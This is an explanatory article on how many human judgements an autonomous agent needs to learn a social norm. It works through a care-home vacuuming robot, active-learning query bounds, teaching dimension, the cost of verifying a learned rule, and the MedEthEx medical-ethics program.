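# How many human judgements an autonomous agent needs to learn a norm

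## What does it mean to learn a norm by asking, and how is the cost counted?

Norm learning means finding out, from people's answers or behaviour, what a group permits, forbids and requires. Researchers in robotics, cognitive science and machine learning study it because robots and software agents increasingly work among people, and the rules of a household, a hospital ward or an office are rarely written down. An agent can learn these rules by watching people, by making mistakes and seeing how people react, or by asking. Asking is the most direct way, but every answer takes some of a person's time. How much time depends on what the agent has to learn, what its designers built in beforehand and which questions it asks. Published figures range from a single example to thousands of judgements.

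### What a norm is

A norm is a standard, shared in a group, that classes behaviour in a given context as permitted, forbidden or required. Breaking it brings disapproval or sanction. A sanction is any visible response that marks an act as a violation, from a raised eyebrow to a dismissal. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand it of one another.

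Norms differ from behaviour that looks the same from outside because people demand that others follow them. Plenty of people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do, so this is a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm. A nurse who always takes the left-hand staircase has a habit, since nobody objects when a colleague takes the right-hand one. Walking upright is a physical constraint, or at least a physical convenience, because it results from human anatomy. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI (2025)* also distinguishes norms from conventions, which nobody expects to be sanctioned for breaking, and from moral rules, which people follow out of conviction whatever others do.

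Scholars differ on whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a community might uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone, whereas *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. The difference matters to a learner because when nobody breaks a norm, nobody reacts, and the learner may have to ask whether the behaviour is a norm or just a habit.

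Current systems do confuse enforced rules with unenforced habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to predict what comes next. They put a newcomer agent into a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. When the members also had verbal tics that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied the tics along with the rule, and it kept copying them when the experimenters penalised it for doing so.

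Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, object to the common assumption that norms represent good behaviour that robots ought to learn. Even an agent that learns a norm perfectly has only learned what a group enforces, and the group may be wrong.

### What the agent has to represent

The kind of agent that Malle and colleagues have in mind must represent the context a norm belongs to, how strongly people insist on it, and how widely they hold it, so a list of permitted and forbidden acts would not be enough.

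An agent that works in several settings needs more judgements, because many norms apply in only one. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A follow-up, *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), compared the ten most frequently named prescriptions and the ten most frequently named prohibitions in each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. So the prescriptions an agent learns in one place will probably be of little use in the next, but a prohibition has a fair chance of holding elsewhere. The eight scenes included a beach, a cave and a library, so more norms may carry over between the rooms of one building, which presumably have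 more in common.

The 2019 paper calls the strength of a norm "normative demand", and the 2020 paper calls it "deontic force" ("deontic" means having to do with duty and permission). English has graded terms for this strength. For prohibitions, they range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on the order of the terms. An agent needs to know how strong norms are because when they conflict, it has to break the weaker one. A norm's prevalence, or how widely people hold it, usually rises with its strength, but not always. When a norm is dying out, people sometimes still demand behaviour that few of them practise.

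Malle and colleagues collect these parts in a formula:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context, A the action, D_f the deontic operator with its force f, on a scale from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (the strongest prescription), and P the prevalence. In an invented example, S is the staff and residents of one care home, C is the corridor during the rest hour after lunch, A is vacuuming, D_f is −0.8, and P is 90%. A nurse who answers "no" to "May I vacuum here now?" gives the agent only the sign of D_f. The agent needs another question to learn the size of D_f, and it needs answers from other people, or at least someone's estimate of what they would say, to learn P.

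### The care-home robot

Suppose a robot vacuums the ground-floor corridor of a care home. Residents sleep behind half-open doors and walk the corridor with frames, and staff push medication trolleys along it. Nobody has written down when vacuuming is acceptable. This setting is comparatively easy for a learner because, as Malle and colleagues point out, a robot in a nursing home faces a limited number of contexts.

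The robot stops a nurse and asks, "May I vacuum here at ten in the morning?" This is a query, a question the agent chooses to ask a person to learn the norm. The nurse's "yes" is a judgement, which is one person's answer to one question about what is permitted, forbidden or better. A query can also be a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options is better or more acceptable, such as vacuuming at seven or leaving the breakfast crumbs until noon. A record of the human cleaner's rounds would be a demonstration. It shows her vacuuming at eleven on Monday, but has no label to show whether vacuuming at nine was forbidden or she was just busy then. If a resident shouts at the robot for vacuuming at seven, the shout is a sanction.

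To learn anything from the nurse's "yes", the robot needs a hypothesis class, the set of norms it treats as possible before it asks. Suppose there are eight candidates: vacuuming is permitted from 7 a.m. onwards, from 8 a.m. onwards, and so on up to 2 p.m. The "yes" for ten o'clock eliminates the four candidates with a later start. The candidates that agree with every answer so far form the version space, which now contains the starts at 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the staff's real rule is "not while anyone on the corridor is asleep", the robot can't learn it from any number of questions about the time, because that rule is not among the eight.

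The robot may also start with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible norms before it sees any evidence. Its designers can treat all eight start times as equally likely or give more weight to nine o'clock, when breakfast is over. They can also get a prior from a language model, since its training text contains many remarks about noise and sleep, though probably none about this corridor.

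If the robot chooses which hours to ask about, it is doing active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls the person who answers the "oracle" and says the aim is high accuracy from as few labelled cases as possible. In passive learning, the agent does not choose its cases or the behaviour it sees. In the traditional form, as Settles describes it elsewhere, people label a large random sample before any learning begins.

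One of his examples, which has nothing to do with norms, can be read in two ways. A program learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy if it had chosen the messages itself and 73% if they were chosen at random. Comparing accuracy at a fixed number of labels measures sample efficiency, which is how well the agent does for a given number of judgements or observations. One can instead measure query complexity, which is the number of queries the agent needs to reach a fixed accuracy with a fixed level of confidence.

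### Three goals that need different amounts of evidence

"Learning the norm" may mean that an agent can state the rule, predict how people would judge new cases, or act without violations. The corridor example shows how much these abilities can differ. We assume that all eight starts are equally likely and that the nurse never errs.

To state the rule, the robot must narrow eight possible norms to one, which it can always do with three well-chosen yes/no questions. Predicting the nurse's verdicts takes fewer questions. The doubtful hours are the seven from 7 a.m. to 1 p.m., and a single question about ten o'clock settles four of them whichever way the nurse answers. For the other three, the robot's best guesses are right with probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so one question gives it the correct verdict for an average of six hours out of seven, or 86%. Acting without violations may take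 no questions, since a robot that vacuums at 2 p.m. every day breaks none of the eight norms. But if the manager wants the corridor done as early as the norm allows, the robot needs the exact rule.

Following a norm can also be harder than stating it. Li and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the true rule of a simulated community and then had it run errands there. It finished an errand without violating the rule in 90.7% of episodes. Since it reached 99.7% of its goals, nearly all the failures were violations of the rule. The test was demanding, because the experimenters arranged each episode so that the shortest route broke the norm, but a conventional planning program with the same rule made no mistakes. Asking more questions would not have helped the language model, because it already had the rule and failed to apply it.

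An agent that learns to judge others' conduct may not follow norms itself, either. The same researchers trained a small model to decide whether another agent's act broke a norm, but its rate of violation-free success on unfamiliar norms stayed at zero. Training it to judge and act together raised the rate to 13.7%. These figures are limited evidence because the model was weak to begin with and could hardly have got worse.

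The reverse failure is an agent that behaves well but cannot give its reasons. Malle and colleagues criticise systems that learn only to behave in line with observed patterns or sanctions. Such systems can identify the best action in a context, but cannot express whether a norm, a desire or a habit makes it the best. A robot of this kind might keep a corridor clean for years, but it would be of little use to a new manager who wants to know which rule it follows and whether that rule is the right one.

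### The units of cost

The most obvious measure is the number of questions the agent asks. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus, including kitchens, libraries and bathrooms. In each place it could ask at most three yes/no questions about whether one of its six actions, such as talking loudly or walking, was permissible. Ayub and Wagner say they set this limit arbitrarily, to avoid annoying the person answering. Pepper could therefore ask at most thirty questions to cover thirty combinations of six actions and five kinds of place, and six combinations still had no answer at the end. Ayub and Wagner call the method active learning, but Pepper picked its questions at random, so it had little of the advantage that choosing questions is supposed to bring.

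One experimenter answered all of Pepper's questions. But if a norm is something a group holds, the count may have to be the number of questions multiplied by the number of people who answer them. In one experiment by Malle and colleagues, 100 participants saw pictures of everyday scenes and pressed a key to indicate whether each of 14 actions per scene was prescribed (or, for some participants, prohibited). Each person therefore answered 14 questions per scene, for a total of 1,400 judgements per scene.

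Human effort can also be measured in minutes. The average "yes" in that experiment took between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, so the 1,400 judgements add up to roughly half an hour of answering, not counting instructions. In a companion experiment, people had up to 60 seconds per scene to type all the norms they could think of, and they produced between 3.7 and 7.4 on average. An open question can take as long as forty or more key presses and return several norms at once, so the number of questions measures neither the time people spend nor the number of norms they supply. Settles gives more extreme cases from speech recognition, where labelling one minute of speech takes ten minutes word by word and nearly seven hours sound by sound. He also reports that the time per label varies from person to person, and that methods which ignore such differences may save nothing over random selection. In the care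 home, calling a manager out of a meeting takes more staff time than asking the nurse standing next to the robot, even if both say only "yes".

Bits measure how much the agent learns. Its uncertainty about the norm is H = −Σ p(n) log₂ p(n), where p(n) is the probability it gives to norm n and the sum runs over the whole hypothesis class. For eight equally likely norms, H is 3 bits. The information gain of a query is the expected reduction in H. Asking the nurse about ten o'clock gains 1 bit, the most a yes/no answer can provide. Asking about seven gains only 0.54 bits, because the answer will most likely be "no", and asking about 2 p.m. gains nothing, because all eight norms permit it. The information gained is also not proportional to the number of people asked. If the first ninety-nine nurses agree, asking the hundredth adds almost nothing to the robot's knowledge of the norm but takes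 as much time as asking the first.

With the same nurse and corridor, the robot can need far more questions if its designers assume a different hypothesis class. Suppose the norm depends on four yes/no facts instead of the clock: whether it is the rest hour, whether anyone is walking in the corridor, whether a bedroom door is open and whether visitors are present. These facts combine into 16 situations. If any pattern of permitted and forbidden situations is possible, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidate norms. When all are equally likely, that is 16 bits of uncertainty, and an answer about one situation gives no information about the other fifteen. The robot must therefore ask 16 questions to state the norm, whereas three were enough before.

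For this reason a count means little without the goal, the hypothesis class and the unit behind it. The robot in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) can learn a norm about people's belongings from one example. Pepper had up to 30 answers, and the key-press experiment collected 1,400 for each scene. These numbers are not directly comparable. Tan and colleagues' robot starts with norms of a fixed form, built from predicates (properties that are either true or false of a thing), and the count of one excludes the work of designing that form. Pepper's answers fill a table with one person's opinions, and the 1,400 key presses measure how far a population agrees. If a second person had answered Pepper's 30 questions, the number of answers would have doubled and the six empty combinations would have stayed empty, but Ayub and Wagner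 would have had some evidence that the other 24 answers described a norm and not one experimenter's taste.

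## How few questions could suffice in principle, and how many does it take to check the result?

The corridor robot needed three questions to tell eight start times apart and sixteen to fill in a table of sixteen unrelated situations. Both figures follow from a general lower bound that depends only on how many norms the agent regards as possible. An agent can reach that bound for only some norms, and checking a norm can take far more judgements than finding it. All of this assumes that people answer without error, and mistaken or conflicting answers raise every figure.

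### The fewest questions that can work

Suppose an agent asks q yes/no questions and then names a norm. It may choose each question in the light of earlier answers, but the answers still form one of at most 2^q sequences, and each sequence leads to one final choice. If the number of possible norms, N, is larger than 2^q, at least two norms produce the same sequence. The agent then names the same norm for both and is wrong about one of them. To be right whichever norm is true, it needs 2^q ≥ N, or

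q ≥ log₂ N.

This bound is for the worst case. An agent can get lucky, for example by first asking "Is nine o'clock the earliest I may start?" and hearing "yes". With eight equally likely start times, that happens one time in eight, and otherwise the question eliminates only one candidate. When all N norms are equally likely, every strategy also needs at least log₂ N questions on average.

The bound rises by only one question each time the number of possible norms doubles. A thousand norms require at least 10 questions, and a million require at least 20. Designers can therefore use a large hypothesis class, provided that the agent can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. The bound also assumes that every answer is "yes" or "no". A nurse who replies "not while people are asleep" may convey in one sentence what would otherwise take many questions to learn.

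### A start time among 1,440 minutes

Suppose the care home has a quiet time that begins at a fixed minute and lasts until midnight, and the robot may vacuum only before it begins. A day has 1,440 minutes, so there are 1,440 possible norms. Since log₂ 1,440 is about 10.5, the robot needs at least 11 questions in the worst case. Binary search, which always asks about the middle of the remaining range, never needs more than 11.

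Suppose the quiet time really begins at 8:30 p.m. The robot asks about noon ("yes"), 6 p.m. ("yes") and 9 p.m. ("no"), which reduces 1,440 possible start times to 180. Questions about 7:30, 8:15, 8:37, 8:26, 8:31 and 8:28 leave only 8:29, 8:30 and 8:31. The nurse then says "no" to 8:30 and "yes" to 8:29, so only 8:30 remains. Asking about each minute in turn from midnight would have taken 1,231 questions.

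Binary search works because this norm has a single boundary. A "yes" for 6 p.m. implies a "yes" for every earlier minute, and a "no" for 9 p.m. implies a "no" for every later one.

An agent that does not choose its cases needs many more judgements. Suppose a nurse judges randomly chosen minutes of the day, and the robot then vacuums only up to the latest minute she approved. Its mistakes all lie between that minute and the true start of the quiet time. They cover more than a fraction ε of the day only if none of the random minutes fell within the stretch of length ε just before the true start. With m random minutes, the probability of that is (1 − ε)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the number of questions binary search needs to narrow the start to a stretch of length ε.

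| Largest share of the day misjudged (ε) | Random cases, for 95% confidence | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

The number of random cases grows as 1/ε, while the number of chosen questions grows as log(1/ε). Researchers call this difference an exponential gain from active learning. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* opens with an example that uses the same kind of threshold. The learner collects about 1/ε cases without verdicts, sorts them, and runs the binary search over them. The agent therefore needs fewer answers from people, but it still needs the cases. When the cases are times of day, the robot doesn't have to collect them, because it can name any minute.

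The nurse probably has no view on whether 8:29 differs from 8:30. Seven questions locate the boundary to within about a quarter of an hour, and the real norm may be no more precise than that.

### One hidden exception

Now suppose the corridor has 60 bedrooms, and staff allow morning vacuuming outside every door except one, where the resident panics at the noise. There are 60 possible norms, so the lower bound is 6 questions. But if the robot can only ask about one door at a time, each "yes" eliminates only one candidate. It may need 59 questions, and on average it needs about 30. The expected gain from the first question is only 0.12 bits. If the robot does not know whether there is an exception, the worst case is 60 questions.

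Asking about the doors in a different order would not help. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves this kind of result by imagining an adversary who has not yet decided which case is special. In the corridor, the adversary answers "yes, you may" to every door as long as another door remains. Those answers always agree with some possible norm, and each one removes only one candidate, so the robot has to ask about all but one of the doors.

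Real norms can take this form. Most of the prescriptions that Malle and colleagues compared appeared in only one of their eight scenes. An agent that knows such a prescription but not its scene, and can only ask about one scene at a time, has to check them one by one. That is tolerable with eight scenes, but not with several hundred combinations of room, hour and resident, unless the agent can ask about groups. With questions like "Is there any door on the east side I should avoid?", it would again need only six for the 60 rooms, so part of the difficulty comes from asking about one case at a time.

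Many norms fall between these extremes. Suppose the home has at most one quiet period a day, at unknown times. If it lasts at least an hour, the robot can ask about each full hour until it finds one inside the period, which takes at most 24 questions. Two binary searches of six questions each then locate the beginning and end to the minute, for a total of at most 36. A quiet period of a quarter of an hour could take 96 questions just to find. Dasgupta finds that, for this class of norms, the number of answers needed ranges from about log(1/ε) when the interval is long to about 1/ε when it is very short or absent.

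This makes it hard to say in advance how many questions the agent will need. The difficulty of the problem depends on the size of the quiet period, which the agent does not know until it has found the period.

### When choosing questions gives an exponential gain

Dasgupta proposed a quantity called the splitting index, written ρ, to distinguish problems that behave like the start time from those that behave like the hidden exception. It is defined using pairs of remaining norms that disagree on more than a share ε of cases. The agent cannot safely stop while both members of such a pair are still possible. A question splits a collection of these pairs by ρ if either answer would rule out at least one member of at least a fraction ρ of the pairs. Apart from logarithmic factors, an agent needs at least about 1/ρ answers, and about d/ρ are enough, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.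 This is the largest number of cases on which the norms in the class can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. It is 1 for a single start time and 2 for a quiet period with two ends.

For the start time, ρ is 1/2 at every level of accuracy, so the number of answers needed grows only with log(1/ε). For hidden exceptions, ρ shrinks to ε, and active learning needs about as many answers as random labelling. Dasgupta pictures the hidden exception as a star, with the norm "no exceptions" at the centre and one spoke for each possible exception, and each question rules out one of those exceptions.

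His analysis also depends on how often useful cases turn up. In one of his examples, adding a small share of unusual cases reduces the number of answers needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), because those cases divide the candidates evenly. But if they make up only one case in a hundred thousand, the agent may have to look through a great many cases to find one. A robot that can describe imaginary situations in words can ask about such cases without waiting for them to happen, provided it can think of them.

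Hanneke introduced a second measure, the disagreement coefficient, which is often easier to calculate. Take all norms that differ from the true one on at most a share r of cases, and measure the share of cases on which any two of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of

(share of cases in dispute) / r.

The coefficient is at most 2 for the evening start time. The norms within r of the truth put the start at most r too early or r too late, so they disagree only on a stretch of length 2r. For the 60 bedrooms, suppose the true norm has no exceptions and the robot passes each door equally often. Each norm with one exception then differs from the truth on 1/60 of cases, but together these norms disagree about every door, so the coefficient is 1 ÷ (1/60) = 60. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives the intuition that active learning is easy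 if good rules disagree on only a small fraction of cases, because the agent can then restrict its questions to that fraction.

Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a simple method that exploits this. The agent goes through cases one by one and asks about a case only if two norms that agree with all answers so far give different verdicts on it. Otherwise it infers the verdict. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed the method in 1994, and it is known as CAL after their initials. Researchers call it "mellow" because it avoids pointless questions but doesn't look for the best one. With a disagreement coefficient θ, it needs at most about θ × d answers, multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). For a start time, that is exponentially fewer than with random cases. For the bedrooms, it saves no answers in the worst case, because every door stays in dispute until the robot asks about it or finds the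 exception.

It is less clear how often practical problems meet these conditions. Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues write in *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* that the exponential gain breaks down for most non-trivial rules beyond a threshold on a single scale, although comparison queries can restore it in some of them. The positive results come with restrictions, and *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* describes two common ones. Researchers either restrict how cases are distributed or let the bound on the number of answers depend on which rule is true. Decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of simple checks, would suit many workplace norms. Under stated assumptions, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a method for learning them in which the number of label queries grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number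 of cases. An agent's designers would still have to argue that the norms of a particular ward or office satisfy such assumptions.

### Proposing a whole rule

So far the robot has asked about one case at a time. Angluin calls each such question a membership query, because the robot is asking whether a case belongs to the unknown set (here, the set of permitted cases). In an equivalence query, the robot proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the person replies with a counterexample, a case on which the proposed rule and the true one differ. In Angluin's poker example, a learner makes a membership query by showing two hands and asking whether the first beats the second. It makes an equivalence query by proposing a description of every pair in which the first hand wins.

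In the corridor, an equivalence query might be "I may vacuum outside every door in the morning. Is that right?" The nurse says, "No, not outside room 17." If the robot knows there is at most one exception, it has found the norm with one question instead of up to 60.

Angluin generalises this into a strategy of majority vote. The agent proposes a rule that gives, for each case, the verdict of most of the remaining norms. Any counterexample is a case on which the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the candidates. About log₂ N equivalence queries are therefore always enough, whatever the norms are. But the agent must be free to propose a rule that is not itself one of the candidates. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one door is forbidden and may propose only norms of that form. It then has to ask "Is room 5 the exception?", and the counterexample may be only "No, room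 5 is fine", which removes a single candidate, so the robot may again need as many as 59 questions.

People may not be able to answer equivalence queries. Angluin herself doubts that it is reasonable to expect correct answers from a human expert. To be sure of a "yes", the nurse would have to check the rule against every room, hour and visitor. She is likely to accept a rule that sounds right and overlook room 17. A wrong "yes" is worse than no answer because the robot then stops asking.

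Membership queries are easier to answer but can be hard to pose. In Angluin's example, an expert judges X-rays of possible tumours. A learning system may be able to specify the features it needs to ask about but not produce a realistic X-ray that has them. A robot that asks in words avoids part of this problem, but a description such as "someone is in the corridor" leaves out much that a nurse would see at a glance.

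### What a helpful teacher can do

A teacher who knows the norm can pick the most informative examples, but an agent has to choose its questions without knowing the norm. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a hypothesis class as the number of examples such a teacher needs to identify the true rule when it is the hardest one in the class to teach. To prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, the paper requires the examples to rule out every other rule in the class for any learner that takes the verdicts at face value.

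For the evening quiet time the teaching dimension is 2, because the examples "8:29 is fine, 8:30 is not" fix the norm. The robot needed 11 questions to find the same two minutes. This is consistent with the log₂ N bound, which applies to an agent that must choose its questions without knowing the norm. A teacher knows the norm, so the choice of examples gives the learner information in addition to the verdicts.

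The gap is useful for norms that combine several conditions. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension for rules of the form "permitted if this and this and this hold" as min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of features and r the number that matter. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* takes the formula from Goldman and Kearns. Consider again the four yes/no facts about the corridor (rest hour, people walking, open doors, visitors). Suppose vacuuming is permitted exactly when nobody is walking and all doors are shut, so that r = 2 and n = 4. The teacher then needs four examples:

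- two permitted cases with an empty corridor and shut doors, one in the rest hour with visitors and one outside it without, which show that the hour and the visitors are irrelevant;
- one forbidden case in which the doors are shut but someone is walking;
- one forbidden case in which nobody is walking but a door is open.

There are 81 rules of this form, since each fact may be required to be true, required to be false or ignored. An agent asking yes/no questions would need at least seven answers to tell them apart.

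A teacher does not always help. If the corridor has no forbidden door but the robot thinks it might have one, even a perfect teacher must show that each of the 60 doors is fine, because any door left out could be the exception. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this kind to show that the teaching dimension can be as large as the number of rules minus one, and that removing a single rule from such a class can reduce it to 1. In the corridor, that rule is "no exceptions". If a manager tells the robot that exactly one door is forbidden, the teacher needs only one example instead of 60, but a robot without a teacher may still need 59 questions instead of 60.

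The teaching dimension also applies to checking, because the examples that would teach the robot a norm also confirm that norm if the robot has guessed it correctly. It takes two questions to confirm the evening start time and 60 to confirm that no door is forbidden.

### Checking a norm without trusting the hypothesis class

Confirming the start time with two questions assumes that the norm is a start time. If the staff also forbid vacuuming whenever a doctor is on her rounds, the answers for 8:29 and 8:30 will not reveal that rule. In practice, the main reason to check the result is that the designers may have chosen the wrong hypothesis class. If the class is correct, binary search already leaves only one norm.

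Random tests do not need that guarantee. Angluin suggests them as a substitute for the equivalence query that people cannot answer. The agent fixes its rule, draws fresh cases at random from the situations in which it will work, and compares a person's verdict on each with its own. If the rule is wrong on at least a share ε of cases, the probability that it passes q tests in a row is at most

(1 − ε)^q.

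If an agent errs on 1% of cases, its chance of making no errors in q independent cases is 0.99^q, which first falls below 5% at q = 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). So the agent needs 299 cases without an error to be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of cases. This is about 27 times the 11 questions it needed to find the start time to the minute.

The number is the same as in the table of random cases because in both calculations at least one of 299 random draws must land in a region that contains 1% of cases. An agent that learns from random cases therefore needs about as many judgements to find a threshold as to check it. An agent that chooses its questions needs far fewer judgements to find the threshold, but just as many for this kind of check.

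For 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is about 3/ε. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes far more, 2,995 cases at 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that a rule with an error rate at or above the chosen limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a rule which has passed is good need not be 95%, since it also depends on how plausible the rule was to begin with.

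The 11 earlier answers do not count towards the 299, because the robot chose those minutes for being close to the boundary and built its rule to fit them. If a test turns up an error, the robot can use the counterexample to revise the rule, but it then has to test the new rule on fresh cases. Each new test is another chance for a bad rule to pass, so Angluin's procedure limits the total risk over all the tests. One way to keep the total under 5% is to allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, which takes about 370 cases for the first and 440 for the second.

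Making this many judgements may not take long. At the speed of the key presses that Malle and colleagues timed, someone could judge 299 pictures in six or seven minutes. A manager could do that once at a desk, but the home would soon stop using a robot that interrupted nurses in the corridor 299 times.

### Knowing when to stop

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, distinguish the number of answers an agent needs to find a good rule from the number it needs to also show that the rule is good. If a home has no quiet period, a robot that starts with that guess has the right norm before asking anything. But to rule out a quiet period of 15 minutes or more, it still has to ask 96 questions, one for each quarter-hour of the day.

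Their main theorem covers an agent that only has to find a good rule, not verify it. For any hypothesis class with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and any passive method, some active method eventually needs fewer answers, except for rules that the passive method would find exactly anyway. For many classes, including the quiet period with two unknown ends, the gain is exponential. But the number of answers includes a constant that depends on the true norm, which the agent doesn't know, so the agent may already have an excellent rule and be unable to tell. If it has to decide for itself when to stop, the advantage can vanish. Hanneke reports that for some rules, no agent that verifies its own result can do better than one learning from random cases.

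A prior can restore some of the advantage. Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell prove in *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning* that an agent which knows the probabilities of the possible rules can decide for itself when to stop asking and always beat the known results for passive learning with the same prior. The corridor example suggests why. If experience from other homes gives only a 1% chance that one of the 60 doors is forbidden, a robot that asks nothing will misjudge on average 0.01 × 1/60 of its cases, or about one in 6,000. That average holds only if the 1% is correct, and in a home that does have a forbidden door, the robot will still misjudge that door.

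Random checks do worst at catching rare, serious exceptions. Suppose that once in a thousand runs the robot meets an ambulance crew with a stretcher, and its rule wrongly has it carry on vacuuming. The probability that 299 random cases include no such run is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. So the robot will probably pass the test, and at ten runs a day it will get in a crew's way about every hundred days. The test gives that error the same weight as leaving crumbs on the floor an hour too long. Lowering ε enough for the test to catch the stretcher error would take about 3,000 judgements, nearly all about ordinary mornings.

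Testing serious cases separately makes more sense. Staff can list the emergencies they know of, and the robot can ask one question about each, however rare it is. No list will be complete, so the robot should also refrain from acting, or ask on the spot, when it meets something that its questions and tests didn't cover. It will therefore keep asking questions throughout its working life.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, show how much the stopping rule can matter. They tested a program that learns rules about the order of events, using a simulated teacher that always answered correctly. One version stopped once its three highest-ranked rival rules gave it nothing to ask about, and the other continued until no remaining rival differed from its own rule. The version that stopped early returned a wrong rule in 44 of 400 runs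 on arbitrary sequences of events and in 135 of 320 runs in small simulated worlds. Sixty random tests exposed all 44 wrong rules from the arbitrary sequences but only 3 of the 135 from the simulated worlds, and 300 tests exposed 21 of the 135. The undetected rules were good rules by the standard of the 299-case test, since they gave the wrong verdict on an estimated 0.2% of random cases at most.

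The version that compared all rivals made no such errors, and it asked fewer than four additional questions on average. Its success depended on a teacher that never erred and a hypothesis class that always contained the true rule. Where designers can count on both, looking for a case that separates the current rule from its remaining rivals takes far fewer questions than random testing. Designers of a care-home robot can count on neither, so the robot would need to compare rivals to choose among the norms they thought of, and to test random cases to find out whether they had left one out.

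## How many judgements have systems that learn explicit rules needed?

Programs that learn norms as explicit rules have needed between one and about thirty judgements per rule. Some of these counts are below the log₂ N bound on yes/no questions because designers and experts had already supplied much of the answer in other forms. The best-known case is a medical program from 2006 that learned its rule from four judgements.

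### Four cases in medical ethics

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a healthcare worker has recommended, the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx compares the two options on three duties from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is free enough from outside pressure and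 from inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit can be absent, moderate or large, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The program was given four of them. The last column of the table gives the better option's scores minus the other option's, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

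| What the patient refuses, and why | Better option | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | (−4, −4, +3) |
| Medicine that only eases some symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe | Accept | (0, −2, +2) |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | (+2, +2, −2) |
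| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | Try again | (0, +4, −2) |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Each verdict supplies one positive and one negative example. For example, a verdict that accepting is better than trying again gives the positive example (−4, −4, +3), and reversing the comparison gives the negative example (+4, +4, −3). The four negative examples therefore required no additional human judgements.

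The learned rule is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty, and an option counts as better if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The program starts with minimums so low that everything passes and raises them until no negative example passes. For the antibiotic case, a minimum of +3 on autonomy alone excludes every negative example, because none has an autonomy difference above +2. The rumour case has a difference of +2 on autonomy, which also occurs in two negative examples, the reversed chemotherapy case (−2, −2, +2) and the reversed surgery case (0, −4, +2). To exclude those, the program also needs minimums of −1 on nonmaleficence and −3 on beneficence.

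| Learned from | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Meaning in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | ≥ 3 | Accept every fully autonomous refusal |
| Rumour | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | Accept other refusals if no harm and at most a moderate benefit is at stake |
| Chemotherapy | ≥ 1 | any | ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake |
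| Surgery | any | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake |

Together the clauses give exactly one answer in each of the 18 cases. In short, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the refusal would lead to any harm or the loss of a large benefit.

### What the four verdicts did not supply

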